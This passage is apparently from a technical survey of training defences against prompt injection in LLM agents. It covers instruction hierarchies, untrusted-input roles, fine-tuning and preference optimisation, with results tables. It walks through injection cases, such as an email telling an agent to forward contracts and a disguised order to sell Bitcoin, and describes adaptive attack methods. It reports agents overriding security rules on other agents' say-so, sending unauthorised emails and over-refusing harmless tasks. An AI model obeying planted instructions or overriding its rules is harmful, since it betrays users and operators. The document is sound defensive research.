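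This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. The correlation could have other causes, since text that sounds like a user may also be more persuasive. But in a related test, rewording the planted text to remove its borrowed style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

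Ye and colleagues point out that an agent can resist a planted instruction either because it registers that the text came from a web page or because it recognises a kind of attack it met in training. The two look the same on a static test, but only the first would protect the agent against an attack with new wording.

One remedy is to change the model's architecture. An ordinary model starts from the same numerical representation of a word whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes models that rotate the representations of data, marking each word as data. These models separated instructions from data better even without dedicated safety training. Developers who keep the ordinary architecture have to teach the distinction through training alone.

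### Ranking the sources of instructions

The instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues developed at OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that agrees with the higher-ranked ones, so a car-sales bot should answer in Spanish when a customer asks it to. If the instruction conflicts with the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, the model should ignore it and carry on, refusing only if it can't.

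The researchers built separate training examples for instructions that agree and instructions that conflict. When instructions agreed, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In the web injection examples, they planted text in the search results and kept the original answer as the target.

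They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. The model also resisted some attacks that they had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Only describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. But the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

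In principle, an agent should follow an instruction on a web page if it agrees with the user's request, such as "Click here" for the score when the user wants a basketball result. The training was stricter than this. The researchers trained the model to ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools, which they identify as something to refine.

OpenAI's successor, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge*, adds a rank for application developers between the system message and the user. It also states the rule exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the top. Then:

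*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user demands it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's demand. The rule is harder to apply to injections, because many of them contradict nothing. An agent can summarize a user's mail and also obey an injected instruction to forward her contracts, so the rule, read literally, would have it do both. The rule blocks the forwarding only if the user's request is taken to exclude anything she didn't ask for. Wallace and colleagues' version avoids this problem by counting unrelated instructions as conflicts.

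Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model wrote lower-ranked messages to make it fail. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of static injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models adaptively. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). This is a real improvement against determined people, but the tasks came from the same simple families as the training data, so the result is weaker evidence about agents with tools. An automated attacker also succeeded more often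 the longer it trained against the finished model.

Here too, a model can protect every password by refusing whenever it sees one. The researchers therefore included harmless requests disguised as forbidden ones, and counted refusing them as a failure. A developer who measured only robustness would have left these requests out, because robustness was slightly higher without them (95.7% instead of 94.1%). But leaving them out lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1%.

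Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how to do it. The OpenAI and NVIDIA training sets they examined contained no conflicts between two goals, such as "summarize the mail" and "forward the contracts." The researchers generated 9,544 such conflicts from artificial text puzzles. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message tells it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct answer is the user's instruction, unaltered, inside the tags. The model has to treat the user's instruction as text to process, just as an agent should treat a stranger's order in an email it is summarizing.

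The researchers used preference optimisation on two open models and measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without conflict. That share rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. Encouragingly, training on such odd puzzles helped with realistic tasks, including those with injections in tool results. The researchers did not try adaptive attacks, so it is unknown how much of the gain would survive them.

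Models may also learn to follow something other than rank, such as position. In an ordinary conversation, the system message is both the highest-ranked text and the first. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these features separately in 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When a policy placed first, in the system message, conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model tested followed the later lines in most cases, but OpenAI's gpt-oss followed the policy in most cases when that model acted. A developer who sees a model obey the system message therefore can't assume that it has learned to defer to higher-ranked text.

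Agents also receive instructions from sources that the early rankings didn't cover, such as saved memory, configuration files and other agents. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about which instruction ranks higher before it starts the task, but only for system and user messages. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends training to five ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models reached only about 40% accuracy on tasks with up to twelve ranks.

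### A separate role for untrusted material

Another approach gives untrusted material its own message role. StruQ, an earlier defence that fine-tunes models on simulated injections, introduced the idea. Chen, Peng and colleagues use a version that calls the role "input". The software around the model puts the user's request in a user message and the text of her emails in an input message. A library then joins the messages into one stream and inserts the markers. If the library is well written, nothing in an email can end the input message and start a trusted one, although an email can still contain an imitation of a marker. The developer trains the model to take instructions only from the trusted messages.

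Unlike the ranking, which lets a low-ranked source give instructions that fit the user's request, the separate role lets it give none. The agent must still use the facts it finds in that source. In one AgentDyn task, a user asked an agent to check the rating of shoes bought that day and, if it was below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The agent found a rating of 3.2 in the untrusted data, looked for alternatives and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. Overall, the model completed 43 of the 60 tasks with this training, the same number as without it.

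Both approaches depend on software that labels text correctly. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models give more weight to text with a trusted label, so a labelling mistake creates a security hole. Models learn to do this even from training data that wasn't designed to teach it, because the assistants in recorded conversations nearly always follow the system prompt.

### Who has authority?

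Chen, Peng and colleagues define the injection problem so that the agent already knows which inputs to trust. They also exclude cases in which the agent should follow an instruction in the data because it fits the user's request. They argue that most real inputs are clearly trusted or untrusted, and the restriction gives every training example a single right answer. But it leaves out many everyday tasks. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data, since the same kind of email can give the agent information in one context and instructions in another.

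A project's setup file may tell a coding agent to run commands. Running them is most of the job if the user asked the agent to get the project running, but it goes beyond her request if she asked only for a description of the project. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues tested the second situation. The original Qwen model tried to run the installer, while the trained model described the project and asked the user before installing anything.

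The model from *SecPO* failed against a harder version. The user asked it to repair a Python environment, and the project's README file claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a small program using MD5, a weak cryptographic method. The agent did both. The researchers warn against confusing relevance to a task with authorisation, and this demand looked relevant. To detect the attack, the agent would have had to work out whether the repair needed the program, which depends more on the software than on who wrote the file. Of 140 successful attacks in the benchmark that included this case, 75 also left the user's task complete, so many users would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

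A user can also deliberately give an email authority by telling her assistant to "do what this email asks". An agent that ignores every instruction in its data would then do nothing, which is plainly wrong. The ranking works better because the email's requests now agree with the user's, but it doesn't determine how far her permission extends. If a supplier's email asks for a signed copy of an order, she presumably meant the agent to send it. If the email also asks for her whole folder of contracts, her words cover that too, but she probably didn't mean it, so the agent should check with her.

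OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the agent. The advice is sound, but it shifts work back to the user, who may want an assistant to avoid having to read every message first.

Chen, Peng and colleagues give an email from someone the user knows as an example of a trusted input. If a thief has taken over that person's account, the "trusted" label is misleading, and a model that respected such labels perfectly would obey the thief. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which someone gained full control of an agent by changing a display name to impersonate another person. In a second case, an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules and keep them in a file that outsiders could edit. Someone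 later added malicious instructions to the file, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails.

An agent may also work with other agents. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some of them had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages. The ranking covers that case, because a message from another agent should not outrank the system message. It doesn't resolve the case of the stolen account if the real colleague could have made the same request. Someone has to verify the sender, either through the software or by asking the colleague through another channel.

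An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe a false bug report that leads an agent to conclude on its own that it should download a certain package. The agent treats the report as data, as it was trained to do, and is still deceived. The researchers expect more attacks of this kind, and note that the right behaviour is hard to specify when the same trick can fool a person.

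## Supervised fine-tuning on attacked tasks

Adversarial training changes a model's weights using inputs that contain attacks or other abuse, each paired with the desired behaviour. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to copy correct actions. A developer can use it when they know what the agent should have done in an attacked task.

### From the worst input to a sample of attacks

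The method became established in image classification, where changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. The standard objective is:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* ∈ *Δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and *δ* is a change to the pixels from the set *Δ* of permitted small changes. The loss *L* is large when a model with weights *θ* gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximization finds the permitted change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two because adjusting the weights can change which *δ* is worst.

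The inner search is practical for images. Pixels are numbers, so the gradient of the loss shows how to change each one to make the classifier do worse. The changes are also too small to alter what the image shows, so the correct label stays the same.

For an agent, *δ* would be the planted text and *y* the correct next action. The search becomes much harder because text is discrete. There is no halfway point between the words "forward" and "delete", so an attacker can't improve a text by continuous adjustments, and an instruction of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10²⁵⁰ forms. It is also unclear what counts as a small change, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a stranger who sends an email can write anything in it.

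He and colleagues also point out that no gradient passes through the tool calls in an agent's run, so the attacker has to try a text, run the agent and look at the result. Their strongest searches make up to about 250 attempts per task. Searching that thoroughly on each of their 560 training cases would take roughly 140,000 runs, and the results would be out of date as soon as training changed the weights.

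Developers therefore train on a sample of attacks instead of the worst one. If they could solve the inner maximum, a low loss there would guarantee a low loss on every attack in the permitted set. A low loss on a sample doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test how well the agent resists attacks outside the sample.

Red-teaming and input filtering are easy to confuse with adversarial training, but neither changes the model. Red-teaming searches for inputs that make a system fail and produces a list of attacks. A developer can then use the list for adversarial training, a combination that security specialists call purple-teaming. An input filter, such as PIGuard, screens the text that the agent reads. Many filters that find something suspicious discard the whole tool result, including facts that the user needs. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard cut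 the success rate of one static attack from 46.19% to 0.24%, but utility under attack fell from 31.90% to 16.19%.

### The correct action as the target

To make a training example against injection, the developer first runs the agent on a clean task and keeps the trajectory only if the agent completed the task. The developer then inserts an attack into one of the tool results and leaves the recorded actions as they were. Let *H*′ₜ be everything the agent has in view at step *t*, including the attack, and let *a*ₜ be the action it took at that step in the clean run. Training minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

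loss = −Σₜ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

The developer usually adds the same loss on clean trajectories, to help preserve the agent's ordinary abilities.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarize the morning's mail. In the clean run, the assistant calls a tool to read the inbox, which returns three messages: a supplier confirms a delivery for Thursday, a colleague moves a meeting to three o'clock, and a stranger advertises a conference. The assistant summarizes them. The developer checks the summary, then adds a sentence to the stranger's message telling the assistant to forward the user's folder of contracts to an outside address. The training example consists of the user's request, the inbox call and the altered messages, with the original summary as the target.

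Suppose that before training, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting a forwarding call and 0.3 to the first word of the summary (the numbers are invented). That first word contributes −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, to the loss. Training might raise its probability to 0.95, which reduces the contribution to about 0.05. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the forwarding call now has a probability of at most 0.05, even though the developer never labelled it as wrong. The loss also counts every later word of the summary.

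A malicious user request needs a different training target because the task, such as defrauding forty pensioners, has no clean version to record. The developer pairs the request with a refusal that contains no tool call and ends the trajectory. A model trained only on such pairs could lower its loss by refusing everything, so the developer also needs examples of harmless requests with completed tasks.

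In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Resist Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bradshaw and Capitella fine-tuned the open model Llama3-8B on 10,000 samples containing injected text, which took about half an hour. Their model only answers questions about emails and articles and calls no tools. In one example, an email announces an office coding competition and ends with an order to add an image link containing a secret string. The target response is a one-sentence summary of the competition. On their own test set, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 64% to 100%.

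Their target summary doesn't mention the planted instruction, and neither does the summary in the email example above. Copying the clean response teaches the agent to ignore an attack without telling the user, who would probably want to know. Bradshaw and Capitella suggest adding training samples that end with a warning. The developer would then have to write new targets instead of just reusing the clean ones.

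StruQ, the defence from 2024 that gave untrusted text its own role, is an early form of this training. It fine-tunes the model to follow the user's instruction even when the data contains another one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* that StruQ's training data came from Cleaned Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, with artificial injections added. Such examples can teach a model that an order in a document is only data, but they contain no sequences of tool calls, so the model gets no practice at keeping to a task while several tool results arrive one after another.

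### Adding an explanation to the action

Wang and colleagues designed Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning to fill that gap and to give the agent reasons as well as actions. They started with recorded runs of 402 user tasks on five services, including hotel booking, email and the Windows command line. The method has four stages.

1. *Writing attacks.* Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a list of the available tools and writes injection tasks that those tools could carry out, 38 in all. A program adds an opening phrase from a pool of 750 templates and puts the result at a random place in some of the tool results. The correct next action stays the same.
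2. *Sampling mistakes.* At every step, the agent proposes three actions of its own with the attack in view. Some of them follow the planted instruction.
3. *Writing a reflection.* Claude sees the attack, the correct action and the agent's three proposals. It writes a short passage in three parts, which restates the user's goal, identifies the injection, and explains why the correct action is better than the proposals and what harm they might have caused.
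4. *Training.* The agent learns to write the reflection and then take the correct action.

In one example, a user wants to save a web article and check that the file is on the list of downloads. The list comes back with an injected instruction to create a folder in a sensitive system directory. One of the agent's three proposals is to create the folder, another is to ask the user whether to go ahead, and the last describes the instruction as an "intermediate requirement" that the agent still has to deal with. The reflection rejects all three, even the question to the user, because asking it presents the injected instruction as a legitimate option.

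With *H*ᵢ for the trajectory so far, *C*ᵢ for the reflection and *a*ᵢ for the correct action, the loss is:

loss = −log *P*(*C*ᵢ | *H*ᵢ) − log *P*(*a*ᵢ | *H*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ)

The first term trains the model to produce the reasoning, and the second trains it to act correctly given that reasoning. This is still ordinary imitation. The model never carries out its bad proposals or sees their consequences, which Claude only predicts. A reflection averages 396 tokens, much longer than most tool calls, so Claude wrote most of the text that the model learns to copy.

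The final dataset contains 3,698 trajectories with 22,339 steps. Besides the 38 injection tasks, it includes 285 ordinary requests taken from other users' trajectories and planted in the same way. Without these ordinary requests, the model could learn to look only for sinister wording.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on AgentDojo with its standard static attack:

| Model | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
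|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.59% → 1.26% | 27.84% → 37.11% | 23.08% → 29.08% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.85% → 0.84% | 57.73% → 50.52% | 50.58% → 49.21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.97% → 1.05% | 60.82% → 51.55% | 50.47% → 46.68% |

The attack success rate fell to about 1% in all three models, but the effect on usefulness varied. With no attack present, Llama completed nine more of the 97 ordinary tasks after training, and Qwen3-8B completed nine fewer. Llama was a weak agent before training, so it may have learned to use tools better from the recorded runs, while the more capable Qwen models had less to gain from them.

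Wang and colleagues also used AgentDyn, the benchmark in which some instructions from third parties are a legitimate part of the task. The attack success rate for Llama fell from 9.82% to 1.96%, and benign utility fell from 11.67% to 10.00%, or from seven tasks to six out of 60. Because Llama failed most tasks even before the training, these results are weak evidence of whether the training made it ignore instructions that it should have followed.

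#### Under an adaptive attack

Wang and colleagues also attacked the models with RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to rewrite injections until they work on a particular target. They trained new attackers against each defended model and tested them on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows an injection in a single step.

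In one case, the user asked for a recent email, and the email's body contained a request to sell 50 units of Bitcoin. The untrained Qwen3-8B ignored the request when it was stated plainly. The attacker learned to introduce it as a "task objective" that called for a suitable response, and the model then mistook it for a new request from the user and placed the order.

| Model | Attack success after the last round | Highest in any round |
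|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with self-reflection | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with self-reflection | 17.0% | 21.5% |

Meta-SecAlign, a defence that uses preference optimisation, did about as well as self-reflection on AgentDojo's static attack, with an attack success rate of 0.95%. It did far worse against the adaptive attack. A real attacker would keep whichever version of the attack worked best, so the peak success rates of 26.5% and 21.5% are a fairer measure of self-reflection than the final rates below 20% that the paper emphasises. These peaks are still far below the other models' figures, but far above the self-reflection models' 1% on AgentDojo, though the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their attacks.

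#### What the reflections contribute

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning from failure. To test this, they trained versions of Qwen3-8B on the same attacked tasks with parts of the reflection removed, and trained new attackers against each version.

| What Qwen3-8B learned to copy | Attack success after the last round |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 59.5% |
| Correct actions only | 60.0% |
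| Correct actions, the user's goal and the injection | 65.0% |
| Correct actions and the full reflection | 17.0% |

The second row shows that the simple version of supervised training, which only teaches the model to copy correct actions in attacked tasks, left this model as vulnerable to the adaptive attack as it had been with no training. Training it to copy a stronger model's account of the goal and the injection didn't help either.

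The improvement came with the last part of the reflection, which compares possible actions. That part contains both Claude's explanation of why the correct action is right and its criticism of the sampled mistakes. Because the experiment removed both together, it can't show whether the model learned from the mistakes or copied Claude's analysis of the choice. Training with the explanation but without the mistakes could have distinguished the two.

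The mistakes also may not need to be the agent's own. All three models learned from the same data, so at least two of them learned from another model's mistakes, and they still improved. Perhaps any realistic wrong action would work as well if it were paired with the right one and an explanation.

The trained model depends heavily on writing out its reasoning. Without the reasoning step, the trained Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%, close to the untrained model's 16.97%. The Qwen models also receive an instruction at run time to think in the same three parts. Giving the untrained model that instruction lowered its rate only to 14.75%, so the protection needs both the training and the written reasoning. The training doesn't make the agent slower, since it shortened the average reasoning from 452 tokens to 370. But an operator who turns reasoning off to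 save money would lose most of the protection, probably without noticing any difference on ordinary tasks.

### Teaching agents to refuse

Researchers have built datasets of malicious requests in which the agent has tools and the correct response is to decline. The two main difficulties are inventing harmful tasks that an agent could carry out and keeping the model from refusing harmless tasks that look similar.

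In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) began by defining 42 general actions, such as searching the web and managing files. They then had a language model combine these into sequences of one to five actions that could serve a harmful purpose. After manual checks, 240 sequences remained. Each action can use several interchangeable tools. A sequence of *N* actions with *M* tools for each has *M*ᴺ versions, so a few hundred sequences can yield thousands of different requests.

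The researchers then wrote harmful and harmless requests for the same sequences. A web search followed by an email could collect details about a victim and send a phishing message, or find a restaurant and invite friends. They also added borderline cases such as security testing and medical research. Because harmful and harmless requests use the same tools, the model can't reduce its loss by treating certain tools as a sign of danger and has to distinguish the requests by their purpose.

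Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless tasks in a simulated environment. The researchers discarded any example in which either model gave the wrong kind of response. The final dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from existing collections of tool use. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on it and tested them on 176 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and 176 harmless counterparts.

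| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

At least in small models, telling the model in the prompt to refuse harmful requests worked much less well than training it on agent tasks. The instruction raised the refusal rate only to 0.6% for Ministral, 44.3% for Qwen and 61.4% for Functionary. Training also led the models to refuse some harmless tasks, most clearly Functionary, which refused one in eight. But all three trained models refused fewer harmless tasks than Claude 3.5 Haiku (15.9%), the model whose refusals they had copied. This may be because their training also included many completed harmless tasks.

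*ToolSafety* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers harm that appears partway through a task as well as harm in the request. Its dataset includes 5,668 examples in which the user asks for something harmful and 4,311 in which the request is innocent but a tool returns harmful content. For instance, a user wants the text extracted from an image, the text turns out to be an attack on immigrants, and the target response declines to repeat it. Another 4,311 examples extend these cases to two to five tool calls each. GPT-4o simulated the user, the assistant and the tools.

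They fine-tuned two open models on a mix of the 14,290 safety examples and about 200,000 ordinary examples of tool use, and compared them with the same models trained on the ordinary examples alone. On AgentHarm, the safety examples raised the refusal rate from 10.80% to 76.14% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.19% to 86.93% for Qwen2.5-7B. The increase was larger when the harm came from a tool during a multi-step task, from 0.58% to 77.32% for Llama and from 1.74% to 96.51% for Qwen.

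Llama's score for completing harmful tasks fell from 36.42% to 5.07%, more than refusals alone would explain. Xie and colleagues read its responses to the harmful requests it had not refused and found that in 62% of them, the model had failed to pass the right details to the right tools. They think this happened because harmful tasks were rare among its examples of tool use. Some of the apparent safety therefore came from mistakes in using tools, which a more capable model might not make.

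Over-refusal depended on the amount of data as well as the mixture. With 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, the model refused 14.77% of harmless tasks. With ten times as many of each, it refused 2.27%, and its score on harmful tasks also fell, from 8.61% to 5.01%. Xie and colleagues suggest that, with too few ordinary examples, the model hadn't learned to use the tools well and refused when it was unsure. If so, a developer can reduce over-refusal by adding ordinary examples, without removing safety examples.

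#### A refusal in the wrong place

*ToolSafety* also contains 224 examples of prompt injection, with refusals as the target responses. In a test with instructions planted in tool results, the trained Qwen model resisted 94.2% of attacks and the trained Llama model 76.7%, compared with 0.6% for each without the safety examples. The test counted only refusals as resistance, so an agent that ignored the planted instructions and completed the user's task would not have counted as resisting.

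Prompt injections make up less than 2% of the dataset, so their direct effect may be small. But about 8,600 other examples teach the agent to stop when a tool returns something harmful, even though the user did nothing wrong. Stopping may be right when the agent would otherwise read hate speech aloud, but it is wrong when one message out of thirty in an inbox contains a threat. A developer who combined this dataset with Wang and colleagues' attacked tasks would give the model opposite targets for similar material, and which one it followed might depend on details the developer never considered.

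### What imitation may not teach

This training teaches a model correct responses to particular attacks, and an attacker can look for others. Bradshaw and Capitella warn that their model is "most definitely" still vulnerable to attacks absent from its training data, despite its perfect score on their test. The results for Qwen3-8B support that warning. After it was trained only on correct actions, whatever it had learned from the examples no longer helped when the wording changed.

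More encouraging results come from He and colleagues, who applied the simple version of supervised training to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using attacks that RL-Hammer had found instead of fixed templates. They then tested the models with one static and two adaptive attacks that were not used in training. The most successful of the three worked in 15.0% of cases on each model. Before training, the static attack alone had worked in 46.19% of a larger set of cases on Qwen and 30.48% on Llama. Training a model to copy correct actions can therefore protect it against some unfamiliar attacks, and the variety of the training attacks probably affects how many. The tests were also easier in one respect than those of Wang and colleagues, who trained an attacker for each target, because the adaptive attacks were written by a model with only four billion parameters.

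Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SafeAgent* whether training extends to unfamiliar kinds of harm. They simulated tasks until an agent was about to do something unsafe, such as deleting too much after a vague request to clean up a system. A second model criticised the unsafe action, the agent tried again, and the researchers trained on the first attempt that an evaluator judged safe. When they left whole types of risk out of the training data, the model still did 28% better on those types than an untrained one, and only 2.3% to 3.6% worse than a model trained on them. Xie and colleagues also report that their models stayed safe with tools unlike any in the training set, although only about ten of the 75 tools tested were that different.

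These results concern new kinds of damage and new tools. Attackers who inject instructions usually want a familiar kind of damage, such as a payment or a leaked file, and vary how they ask for it. A model could generalise well from lost files to leaked passwords and still mistake a cleverly worded injected instruction for the user's own, as the untrained Qwen3-8B did with the Bitcoin request.

Imitation can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and the training examples don't correct this. In He and colleagues' experiment, benign utility fell after supervised training from 61.86% to 49.48% for Qwen3-4B and from 40.21% to 15.46% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though the training included clean tasks. They suggest that the models had begun to refuse or stop early when a harmless tool result contained text phrased as a command. A recorded trajectory shows the right action but gives the model no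 feedback on the actions it would choose itself. For example, if the email assistant starts abandoning its work whenever a colleague writes "please send me the figures", the recording doesn't mark that as a mistake.

The same limitation affects recovery from errors. The recorded trajectories come from successful runs, so all the earlier actions in them are correct. A deployed agent has to continue from its own earlier actions, including bad ones. Suppose the email assistant has followed the stranger's order far enough to open the folder of contracts. Its context now shows it already helping the attacker, a situation the training never included, and its previous step may make the next one look natural.

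Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning only partly addresses this. The model reads about bad actions in the reflections, but every training trajectory continues from the correct action, so it never practises continuing after a bad one. Zhou and colleagues train the agent to choose a different action when it is about to take an unsafe one, but they also cut off the recorded history before the mistake. An assistant that has already sent the contracts should stop, tell the user which files went to which address, and help her limit the damage. A developer could write examples of this by hand, but would have to guess which mistakes the agent will make.

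## Learning from comparisons and from trial

A model that learns only by copying correct actions gets little information about wrong ones. A developer can mark the email assistant's forwarding call as wrong by pairing it with the correct summary and training the model to prefer the summary. The developer can also let the assistant respond to the attacked inbox and score its response, so that training covers the mistakes this model makes.

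### Pairs of good and bad responses

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) used preference optimisation against prompt injection. Each training example contains an input with a planted instruction, a good response that follows the user's instruction, and a bad response that follows the planted one. Nobody has to label the responses, because the developer who plants the instruction knows which response obeys it.

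*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-weight model trained with a revised method. The pairs come from Cleaned Alpaca, the general collection that also supplied StruQ's training data. The developer takes a task with accompanying text, such as an article to summarize, and inserts the instruction from a second, randomly chosen task into that text. The undefended model then does each task separately. Its answer to the first task is the good response in the pair, and its answer to the second is the bad one.

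Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) write in *RAISED* that SecAlign always planted the instruction at the end of the text, so a model could learn to ignore whatever came last. Meta-SecAlign puts it at the beginning or the end at random and gives untrusted text its own message role.

Let *x*′ be the attacked input, *y*⁺ the good response and *y*⁻ the bad one. *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and *P*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the undefended model gives to it. Direct preference optimisation computes a margin *m* and minimises a loss that shrinks as the margin grows:

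*m* = *β* [ log( *P*(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / *P*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*′) ) − log( *P*(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / *P*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*′) ) ]

loss = −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The constant *β* is 0.1 in most of these experiments. The loss is close to zero when the margin is well above zero, so training concentrates on examples with low margins.

On SEP, a set of 9,160 text tasks with planted instructions, this training cut the success rate of static attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 98.9% to 2.9%. But PISmith, an adaptive method that trains a separate attacking model for each target, still succeeded in 94.0% of cases within ten attempts. Chen, Peng and colleagues, who report these figures, attribute this weakness to both the loss function and the use of weak attacks in training. Their method, SecPO, changes both.

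### A different reference for the loss

The *P*₀ terms keep the trained model close to the original, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. On an attacked input, however, the original model tends to obey the attacker, which makes it a poor model to stay close to. Ideally, the trained model would respond to the attacked input as the original responds to the clean one, *x*. The developer can compute that behaviour during training, because every attacked input started as a clean one. SecPO therefore uses the clean input in the two *P*₀ terms and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged:

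*m* = *β* [ log( *P*(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / *P*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( *P*(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / *P*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ]

Suppose the log-probabilities for one example are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Model and input | Good response | Bad response | Lead of the good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, attacked input | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Undefended model, clean input | −20 | −80 | 60 |
| Model in training, attacked input | −30 | −50 | 20 |

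Each margin *m* is *β* times the difference between the lead in the model being trained and the lead in the reference. The usual margin is 0.1 × (20 − (−40)) = 6, which gives a loss of about 0.002. SecPO's margin is 0.1 × (20 − 60) = −4, which gives a loss of about 4.02. Both losses would change the model in the same direction on this example, but how strongly they do so is proportional to σ(−*m*), which is 0.0025 for the usual loss and 0.98 for SecPO, about 400 times as much.

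The usual loss measures how far the model has moved from the original model's behaviour under attack. If an attack completely fooled the original model, this loss is easy to reduce, so training soon stops improving the model on the examples where it was weakest. SecPO instead measures how far the model still is from its behaviour without the attack. The two losses are the same when the planted instruction never affected the original model's preference.

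Raising the learning rate would not have the same effect, because SecPO strengthens the training update for some examples much more than for others. In a training run on Llama-3.1-8B, the usual loss lowered the average log-probability of the bad responses to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. At either value the model would practically never produce those responses, so any benefit from the further drop must come from its effect on responses to other attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues also prove that minimising the SecPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward while staying close to the ideal model. The proof assumes that the preference labels follow a certain probability model, but the researchers don't show that this holds for pairs built this way, so the case for the loss rests mainly on the experiments.

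### Stronger attacks during training

The second change replaces the randomly planted instructions with attacks written against the model as it trains. For each training input, the search works as follows:

1. It starts with eight versions of the planted instruction, written from templates that use devices such as false authority, urgency and role play.
2. The model in training responds to each version. A second language model scores each response from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal and suggests improvements.
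3. A third language model rewrites each version using the scores, the suggestions and its recent attempts.
4. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the highest-scoring version goes into the training pair, even if it did not succeed.

In one example, the user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a given range. There is also a planted instruction, presented as a "System Note", to give an anagram of the word "fire" as a final validation step. The good response contains only the program.

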